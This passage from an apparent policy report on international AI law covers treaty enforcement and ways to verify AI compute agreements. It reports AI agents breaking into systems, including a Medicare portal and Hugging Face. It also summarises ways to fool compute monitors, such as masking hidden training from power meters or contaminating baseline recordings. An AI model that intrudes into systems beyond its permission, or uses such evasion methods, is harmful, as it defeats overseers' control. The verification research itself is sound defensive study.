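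By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the signatories wanted, and with only weeks left they were very unlikely to meet the deadline. The Geneva conference had dealt with one of the organisers' examples, lethal weapons without meaningful human control, and had not produced even a mandate to negotiate a ban. The lack of progress suggests that support from scientists and former ministers has not yet persuaded the governments whose consent a treaty would need, though missing the deadline wouldn't prove that red lines are a bad idea.

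*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' own warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Governments could start without a treaty by explaining how existing law applies to AI, as Harold Koh did for cyber operations in a well-known 2012 speech when he was the US State Department's legal adviser. But if the warnings concern systems too dangerous to build, that explanation will not be enough, because no general rule forbids building them.

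*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, recommends separate regimes for particular problems rather than a general AI treaty. It argues that a narrower subject makes agreement easier because states have less to bargain over. Its main example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, which in its view is ready for international regulation.

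Six months later, the Geneva conference failed to open treaty negotiations on that subject. The narrow topic had helped the experts produce a detailed draft, but the states most likely to use the weapons still objected. Narrow regimes may work better where the leading powers gain from restraining each other, as they do with control over nuclear launches. Such regimes may also leave out dangers that don't fit within a single subject, since the same model can help with hacking, weapons research and propaganda.

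### Missing, vague and unenforced rules

The gaps call for different remedies, and some of them need no treaty.

| Problem | State of the law | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A state or company trains a system that many consider too dangerous to build | Missing: due diligence requires care but sets no ceiling | An agreed limit |
| A state recklessly releases an agent that harms other countries | Vague: states dispute what due diligence requires in cyberspace | Official statements, technical standards and court decisions |
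| An army uses autonomous weapons against people | Vague: some uses are already unlawful, but no rule bans the whole category | Agreed interpretations, or a new treaty for a complete ban |
| A commander launches a weapon despite suspecting that it is unreliable | Missing in the International Criminal Court's statute, although another tribunal accepted recklessness | An amended statute or national criminal law |
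| A manufacturer's defective weapon kills civilians | Missing at the international level | A treaty or national liability law |
| An army launches a weapon whose effects it cannot predict | Unenforced: the attack is already unlawful | Access to evidence, and pressure on the state |
| A company lets its chatbot make sexual images of real people | Mostly unenforced, with gaps in some national laws | Regulators with the power and will to act |

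These categories overlap in practice. A state accused of breaking a vague rule can almost always argue that it complied, which makes other states less willing to impose sanctions. The rule then stays vague because few cases reach a court that could clarify it. Enforcement and clearer rules therefore depend on each other. A few court rulings on due diligence might do as much to define reasonable testing as a new treaty, but a court can rule only if it has jurisdiction and someone has the evidence to bring a claim.

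## Does enforcement make international law work?

The argument for enforcing existing law instead of writing new law depends on the assumption that enforcement changes what states do. Researchers have tested this assumption on older treaties. The largest test supports it, but the evidence is weaker than the test's conclusions suggest.

### What the largest review of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines whether treaties achieve their aims. Steven Hoffman, who led the ten-year project, says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis, as medical researchers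 do with clinical trials. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says the team analysed 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. A few treaties appeared to do harm. The worst results were for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the team associated with poorer human-rights practices and more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

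The team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight by a treaty body, transparency requirements and enforcement mechanisms. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were linked to better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without them. Poirier defines enforcement mechanisms as provisions that let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific sanction or consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body.

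Hoffman and colleagues conclude that enforcement mechanisms have "the potential to improve" treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman go further in their brief for policymakers, advising that future treaties in these other areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without such mechanisms. The evidence better supports the first, more cautious conclusion.

### What this means for proposals that stop at monitoring

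Many proposals for AI, including the Partnership on AI's, would create oversight and transparency but no sanctions. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention takes the same approach. If older treaties are a guide, such measures will do little to change the behavior of an unwilling government.

Sanctions still depend on some kind of monitoring, because a treaty body cannot penalise a breach that nobody has found. "Oversight" covers very different activities. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors carry out routine and special inspections, with most human-rights treaties, whose monitoring bodies rely heavily on what governments report about themselves. A finding about oversight in general may therefore be weak evidence about inspections.

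Even self-reporting may do some good. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, cite research that associates reporting to human-rights monitoring bodies with better practices, contrary to earlier claims that such reports make no difference. For AI, monitoring could also support enforcement under national law. If an international body told the British government that a laboratory in London had hidden a dangerous test, the government could act against the company under whatever powers Parliament had given it, even if the treaty had no sanctions.

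### How much weight the evidence can bear

Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that already intend to follow a rule are usually the most willing to accept it. A researcher who compares members with non-members may therefore credit the treaty with compliance that would have happened anyway.

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, used a placebo test to measure how serious this problem is. They took 94 analyses from 16 published studies of matters with little or no connection to trade, such as torture and literacy. To each analysis they added a variable for membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Membership appeared to matter in about 34 per cent of the analyses, compared with the 10 per cent or so expected by chance. A treaty on trade in endangered species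 appeared to matter about as often, and seemed to reduce infant mortality by 8.1 per cent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

Two of the largest beneficial effects in Hoffman's review were associated with GATT, and surprisingly, they concerned child labour and migration rather than tariffs. The placebo test, published six years before the review, raises doubts about this result. Trade may reduce child labour by making families richer, but Chaudoin and colleagues found that data of this kind can also produce such a link where none exists. They didn't test trade outcomes, so their findings don't weaken the evidence that trade treaties change trade policy.

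Selection also does not prove that treaties are powerless. One scholar had argued that the countries that accepted a commitment to the International Monetary Fund were already inclined to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can "both screen and constrain", meaning it can attract countries that are likely to comply and still hold them to their promise later.

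The same problem affects the result on enforcement. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they expect to keep, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. They may also insist on sanctions where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would have the opposite effect. The review's evidence cannot show which effect is larger.

It also has little evidence on security. It covers 53 treaties across six policy areas, an average of about nine per area, and arms control is the area closest to an agreement on dangerous AI. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied many of these treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit.

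The definition of enforcement matters too. The team's published research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism alongside fines. Poirier's later definition, which requires a specific consequence from a legal authority, seems narrower. If public criticism counts as enforcement, the review's findings support monitoring proposals more than they first appear to.

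The timing of the effects is harder to explain. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. But a treaty's sanctions normally become available only once it is in force. Hoffman and colleagues think that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation, as negotiations bring officials, campaigners and journalists together and change what governments regard as normal. Sanctions might still influence a government that expects to face them later. Governments willing to accept sanctions may also have been the most serious about the treaty from the start.

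Smaller negotiations seemed to produce better treaties. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries, which may have more in common or feel more accountable to one another. A few states host most of the companies that build advanced AI, which suggests that an agreement among those states would work better than a treaty drafted by all 193 UN members. However, the governments left out would be affected by rules they had no part in writing.

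### Why states break their promises

Legal scholars debated enforcement for decades before anyone pooled the statistical evidence. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) claim that states usually try to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules by habit, and reconsidering every commitment would take too much time. Most leaders also feel some obligation to keep a formal promise.

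Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally tend to comply. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They treat this tendency as a useful starting assumption and believe that deliberate breaches are rare.

Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to three other causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the capacity to carry it out, or the changes it requires may take time. The remedies are then clearer rules, technical and financial help, and better procedures for settling disputes. They doubt that sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise, work well.

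The slow warning to Australia about the Medicare intrusion partly fits this account, although OpenAI is a company, not a state. A clear deadline and a staffed hotline would probably have helped more than the threat of a large fine.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that a good compliance record may only show that states make promises that are easy to keep. They compare states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time but still make few mistakes because they have switched from Mahler to Haydn. A low rate of violations, they argue, therefore doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary.

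To judge how well states comply with a treaty, we need to know how much it demands of them. Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. They illustrate it with two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and promise to cut it. In their model, as the promised cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the more important result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

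Downs and colleagues then look for deep agreements that lasted without enforcement, and find few. The second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required far more of its members, and they cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

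Some later arms treaties don't fit this argument well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles but had no provision for sanctions. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but suspect that much of their success was due to the political changes that ended the Soviet Union.

Both accounts can be right, but about different kinds of commitment. Leading AI developers already publish safety policies, so a treaty that required them to do so would require little change, and clear wording and technical help might be enough to secure compliance. A treaty that made them stop training above a fixed level of compute would cost them money, and their governments might lose a military advantage. The temptation to cheat would be strong, so the account by Downs and colleagues fits that kind of agreement better.

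### Exclusion as a form of enforcement

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that law enforcement includes more than police and prisons, which are what people usually have in mind when they say that nobody enforces international law. Medieval Iceland had no police, and its courts enforced judgments by declaring offenders outlaws, whom nobody was allowed to help. The medieval Church excommunicated people. Both communities punished wrongdoers by withdrawing the benefits of membership, which Hathaway and Shapiro call "outcasting".

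States often enforce treaties this way. If the WTO's judges find that a country has broken trade rules and it refuses to change, its trading partners may withdraw trade benefits of equal value. Hathaway and Shapiro stress in *Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011) that this is much more than shaming, because the wrongdoer loses something it wants.

Their argument may also explain why trade treaties seem to work with or without an enforcement clause. Either way, a government that breaks its promise can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs. Human-rights treaties have no such built-in threat, because a government gains nothing by torturing its own citizens in response to torture elsewhere.

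Some environmental treaties use trade restrictions as leverage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bars members from trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. Under MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, ports can turn away ships that do not meet its technical standards. Barrett (2024) credits these restrictions for both treaties' success, because each new member makes it more costly to stay out. In 1994, Scott Barrett had written that the Protocol might have achieved little beyond what states would have done anyway, a passage that Downs and colleagues later quoted. Both judgements may be reasonable, since members have greatly strengthened the Protocol since its early years.

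Outcasting has limits, which Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge. It works only if membership brings benefits worth losing, and it favours powerful states over weak ones. The WTO shows the second problem. It has had no working appeal court since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. Since the court has no members, a country that loses a case can often avoid a final ruling by appealing.

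For advanced AI, exclusion could mean losing access to chips, cloud services or large markets. These are valuable, but the United States controls many of them, so other countries would struggle to withhold them from it or its companies.

### Biological weapons: a clear rule and no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It does not mention synthetic biology, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* includes the convention among binding agreements that lawyers generally interpret as technology-neutral.

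The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that looked after its official text. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines.

The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action there. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.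 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Members later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

The rule was clear, but detection failed. Even if it had succeeded, the Soviet veto would probably have prevented compulsion. AI poses a very similar detection problem, because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory, and the same AI model can find software flaws for a defender or an attacker. With AI, too, insiders may be the first to expose a breach, as Pasechnik was. The resemblance is weaker for the largest AI training runs, which need data centres that are harder to disguise.

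### Nuclear inspections in Iraq: access after a war

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and so promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s, but in practice its inspectors checked the nuclear material and sites that Iraq had declared. At the same time, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research complex that the inspectors regularly visited.

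After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required it to accept inspections anywhere, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered the main parts of its nuclear weapons programme within months. Iraq resisted the inspections. In September 1991 its forces surrounded a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents on weapons design. But by the late 1990s inspectors had destroyed or removed the programme's main facilities and materials.

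Inspections can clear a state of suspicion as well as expose violations. In March 2003, about two weeks before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American investigators later reached the same conclusion.

The agency's members responded to the original failure by approving a model Additional Protocol in 1997. It requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples there to look for traces of secret work. Each state must agree to the protocol separately, and more than 140 have done so. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

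In Iraq, the rule was adequate, but inspectors missed the violations because they lacked access. Compelling Iraq to comply then worked, but only after a military defeat and under sanctions that caused great suffering among ordinary Iraqis. No government could sensibly plan to enforce AI rules this way.

The failure at Tuwaitha has a close parallel in AI. A regulator that examines only the models a company chooses to release would have missed the experimental model that entered the Australian portal. Nuclear material is easier to trace, however, because it leaves physical residues, while copying a model's weights does not. The case also suggests that enforcing existing law may require new law. States already had a rule against the weapons, but they needed a further agreement before inspectors could routinely look for undeclared work.

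### Chemical weapons in Syria: known attacks and a protected government

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but customary law already prohibited the attack. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed on a plan with Russia, Syria's main ally, under which Syria joined the Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction.

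Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. That October, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

In June 2018 the Convention's members got round the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers in Syria. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation. This was a mild form of outcasting, and losing the vote did little harm to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who remained in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

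The ban on Syria's use of chemical weapons was clear throughout. Investigators missed part of Syria's stockpile, but they established who had carried out several of the attacks. Compulsion worked in 2013, when Russia supported the deal to eliminate the stockpile and the United States threatened force, but it failed when Russia protected Syria, its ally. The American threat was also hard to justify under the UN Charter.

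Vetoes could also block enforcement on AI, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each use one to protect itself or its friends. But the evidence would be different. Investigators could compare sarin from an attack with chemicals from Syria's stockpile, whereas the best evidence of what an AI agent did may be activity logs held by the company or ministry that ran it.

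### Cyber operations: agreement on the law and little change in conduct

In 2013, a UN group of government experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers. All UN members accepted this by consensus in 2021. Dias and Sagoo cite these discussions as a model for AI. The discussions clarified the law, but it is less clear that they made states behave better.

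In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The United States, the United Kingdom and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. Russia denied responsibility. In 2020, the European Union sanctioned the military unit accused of the attack, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers. No state took Russia to an international court, and Russian hacking of other countries continued.

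The general rule was not in doubt, but states disagreed about what it prohibited, and governments that blamed Russia seldom said which rule it had broken. Governments were able to establish who was responsible, though they took about eight months to announce their findings. The sanctions and criminal charges limited some individuals' ability to travel or use foreign banks, but did not give Russia enough reason to stop.

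Of the four records, this one is the closest to advanced AI. AI agents carry out many of the same operations, the tools spread easily, states can hide behind private groups, and the disputes over sovereignty and due diligence are the same. But with agents, it is harder to tell whether a person ordered an attack. Tracing NotPetya to a military unit left little doubt that people had ordered it. If investigators trace an agent's intrusion to a ministry, they will also need the agent's instructions and records to know whether anyone asked it to break in.

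## Could breaches involving AI be detected?

Existing international law mostly forbids harmful conduct, such as breaking into another government's computers or attacking civilians. Most research on verifying AI agreements, however, concerns limits on building AI, such as a cap on the compute a company may use to train a model. No general rule of international law sets such a limit, so the most developed verification methods would check compliance with rules that states have not yet made.

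Investigators also face different problems under the two kinds of rule. An intrusion or an air strike has a victim, who may notice it and complain, and the hard part is proving who did it and why. A company that secretly trains a model above a cap may not harm anyone at the time, so nobody complains and inspectors have to look for the breach themselves. Checks on compute could still support existing law, because a government that knows what runs in its data centres can better exercise due diligence and will find it harder to plead ignorance if something goes wrong.

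### What evidence would show a breach?

| Rule | Evidence that would help | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty and non-intervention | Traces on the victim's systems, and the agent's instructions and activity logs | The victim holds the traces; whoever ran the agent holds the rest |
| Due diligence | Incident reports, safety audits, and records of what officials knew and did | The company and its government |
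| Human rights | Records of individual decisions, and audits that compare errors across groups | The agency that uses the tool, and its supplier |
| Law of armed conflict | Weapons tests, target profiles, mission records, and debris and witnesses at the scene | The army and the manufacturer, apart from what remains at the scene |

For all of these rules, the suspected party holds much of the best evidence. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI had the agent's instructions and logs. Discrimination is also hard to see from outside because an auditor can find it only by comparing a tool's error rates for many people from different groups.

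Even complete records leave some legal questions open. A log can show that an agent deleted names from an electoral roll, but it may not show whether a government meant to coerce anyone. A drone's records may show what it hit but not how much civilian harm the commander expected. Investigators still need orders, messages and witnesses to establish what people intended or expected.

### Tracing an agent to whoever ran it

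The victim of an intrusion can see what an agent did and which accounts and network addresses it used. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), none of this identifies the company that supplied the model or the customer who was using it. The supplier keeps detailed logs linked to customer accounts, but it runs many sessions at once and has no efficient way to match an outsider's complaint to one of them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI was separately investigating odd behaviour in one of its own tests.

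The proposed remedy is a protocol that turns the victim's observations into a request, which the supplier can quickly match to a session. Agents would not have to reveal their owners to every website they visit, so ordinary users would keep some privacy. The protocol would do little for a victim that has noticed nothing, as seems to have been true of Services Australia. It would also do little against a state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because no supplier keeps logs there. Human hackers are hard to trace too, so agents have worsened an existing problem.

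*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law article, distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties an AI agent's act to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another. Thick identification is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. The article recommends it so that the law can hold agents themselves liable where no human is well placed to prevent the harm. International law holds states responsible, so a victim state mostly needs thin identification. If a ministry's agent makes 200 copies of itself and one of them wrecks a power station, it makes no legal difference which copy did it. But the victim state must also connect the human to a state, and a customer account in a false name does not establish that connection.

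Better logs would help with both. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier that is cryptographically linked to its model version and settings and appears in each log entry. The log would record every request for a credential and show signs of any tampering. Such a log could have settled whether OpenAI's model retrieved credentials from the Australian portal, but only if OpenAI had shown it to someone outside the company.

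### Four checks on compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a detailed account of how states could verify rules on building and deploying advanced AI. Their scheme covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Companies would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then try to answer four questions:

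1. Did the company do the work it declared? Inspectors could rerun random segments of a training run on computers they trust and see whether the results roughly match.
2. Did the declared work comply with the rule? If the rule set a safety standard for models, inspectors could test the model against it.
3. Did the declared chips do anything else? Inspectors could compare the total work the chips did with the work the company declared, a method called compute accounting.
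4. Does anyone have a large cluster that they have not declared?

If all four answers are satisfactory, a large violation is very unlikely, although a cheat might still combine several small ones. A sensible cheat would target the check that is easiest to evade, so the scheme is only about as reliable as that check. For example, excellent tests of declared models achieve little if a company can hide a second data centre.

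### Six ways to carry out the checks

Baker and colleagues identify six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all four questions, so inspectors who used several might catch with one layer what they missed with another.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The chip signs records of the work it has done | Limited versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
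| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments outside the chip measure power draw or other physical signals | Needs research, though prototypes worked on single chips in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state |
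| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, with the same doubt |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but other states may not trust the findings |

The chip features offer the clearest view of what a chip is computing, but they have a poor security record. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A fault built into the hardware often can't be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps avoid some of this difficulty because engineers could add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. The device is so far a schematic design, and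 it does not address hidden clusters.

Whistleblower programmes rely on large projects involving many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies should regularly send employees to private meetings in a building that inspectors control, so that the companies cannot tell who reported something. A government could respond by letting only a few loyal people know about a violation. Even a large workforce may keep a secret for years, as happened in the Soviet biological weapons programme. AI companies may also need fewer human engineers as they automate more of their work, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

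### When inspectors can replace missing technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews verification methods, most of which would need years of research before anyone could use them. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, engineers could build chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer servers around the world, but this works only if nobody can extract the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. As soon as a government let them in, inspectors could instead visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

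Access can also help limit what chips do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. The outside connections would be fast enough to send text to users, but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any of the company's code.

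*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the methods in much the same way. Physical inspection and power monitoring are usable now, while meters inside the chip and cryptographic proofs of training are still in research. But usable methods may still be inconclusive. An inspector who counts 10,000 chips knows where they are but not what they are computing, and recent experiments show that power monitoring is much more useful for some questions than for others.

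### What the 2026 prototypes can show

A sensor on a chip's power supply can reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip during hundreds of short jobs. Their software distinguished training a model from running a finished one, and both from work unrelated to AI, with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. The software still detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, detection fell as low as 48 per cent until they added a second test.

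That method requires examples of forbidden work to learn from. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a chip doing only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method's weakness is that the recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold could be contaminated. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control both the sensor and what the chip does during the recording. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who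 adapts to it. The results are promising, but nobody has yet tried the method in a working data centre against a company determined to cheat.

### A worked example of compute accounting

Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising the kind of work. Suppose that an agreement requires a company to declare all its large computing jobs. Inspectors count 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the inspectors assume that these achieve 40 per cent of their maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

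10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The company's declared jobs account for 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That leaves about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, a quarter of the total, which corresponds to 5.6 million of the 21.6 million chip-hours.

Whether a gap of this size matters depends on the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The missing computation is about eight times the lowest ceiling but less than 1 per cent of the highest.

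The inspectors could conclude that the company has something to explain, but not that it trained a secret model, because the 40 per cent was an assumption. If the chips achieved 30 per cent, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations and there is no unexplained work. Some chips may have stood idle or worked on training runs that failed. Engineers also often make chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing the result, so the hardware performs more operations than the declared job seems to need. A wrong assumption could also hide a violation. If the chips achieved 50 per cent, the unexplained work is twice as large as the inspectors think.

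Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate the highest utilisation the company could realistically achieve, and help honest companies reach it so that inefficiency does not make them look suspicious. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check whether power use over time fits the declared jobs.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter could reveal hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips, and found that a meter alone is a weak check. Every operation uses energy, but the amount can double depending on which numbers the chip multiplies, even when the number format stays the same. Someone can therefore run the declared work on numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, so that the total on the meter looks normal.

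In one study's experiments, a cheating run used the same energy as an honest one while doing extra work equal to as much as 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. According to the study's calculations, an energy meter might fail to rule out even 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.

The missing work in the example is about 10 per cent of the chips' maximum capacity. If the A100 results carried over, a meter could not show whether the gap was real. With all the additional checks and assumptions, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the uncertainty to 5.9 per cent, which would be low enough to detect a gap this large. But this requires, among other things, that inspectors observe the chip's clock speed, which they cannot yet do reliably. The researchers also do not know how to extend the calculation from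 one chip to a whole data centre.

Inspectors would probably learn more by asking for job records and interviewing the engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest following unsatisfactory answers with a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and eventually a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. Even a perfect match between declared and measured work would not clear the company, because it might have other chips elsewhere.

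### Hidden data centres

The data centre in the example is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks too large for their fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

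Sales records are another way to look for hidden chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimates rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

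Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Tracking works best for new chips and does little to find those that have already disappeared. It becomes more important as engineers get better at training one model across many sites. Several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could then do the work of a large one, and inspectors would have to monitor all of them.

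### Breaches too small to find by counting chips

Compute accounting would not have caught the intrusions of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the AI Security Institute's test network had a median cost of $168, which would buy 168 chip-hours even at a price of only one dollar per hour. The 5.6 million missing hours in the example would be enough for more than 30,000 such attacks, so no realistic compute audit would detect one.

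Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale. Other breaches leave no distinctive trace in compute. A police force that uses facial recognition on a peaceful protester runs the same software on the same chips as one looking for a bomber, so only the case file shows the difference.

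Enforcing existing law requires different evidence from enforcing a cap on AI training, and much of it is more conventional. Companies can keep better logs, regulators can require incident reports, and auditors can examine decisions about individuals. These measures don't depend on a breakthrough in chip design, but they all require access to records that companies and governments prefer to keep private.

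### Secrecy and the abuse of monitoring

Governments sometimes have good reasons to resist inspections. A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival state could use an inspection to steal them. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors test models on a computer cluster that both sides guard and that releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The sensors and network taps used for monitoring could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, so both sides would need to examine the designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. Governments seem very unlikely to accept even these arrangements for their most secret military systems.

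Monitoring can itself threaten human rights. Logs that help trace an agent may also contain its users' private conversations, and a government that can demand them after an attack could also demand them to find its critics. Any power to demand logs would have to meet the usual conditions for limiting a right. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

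### Testing weapons sold to African states

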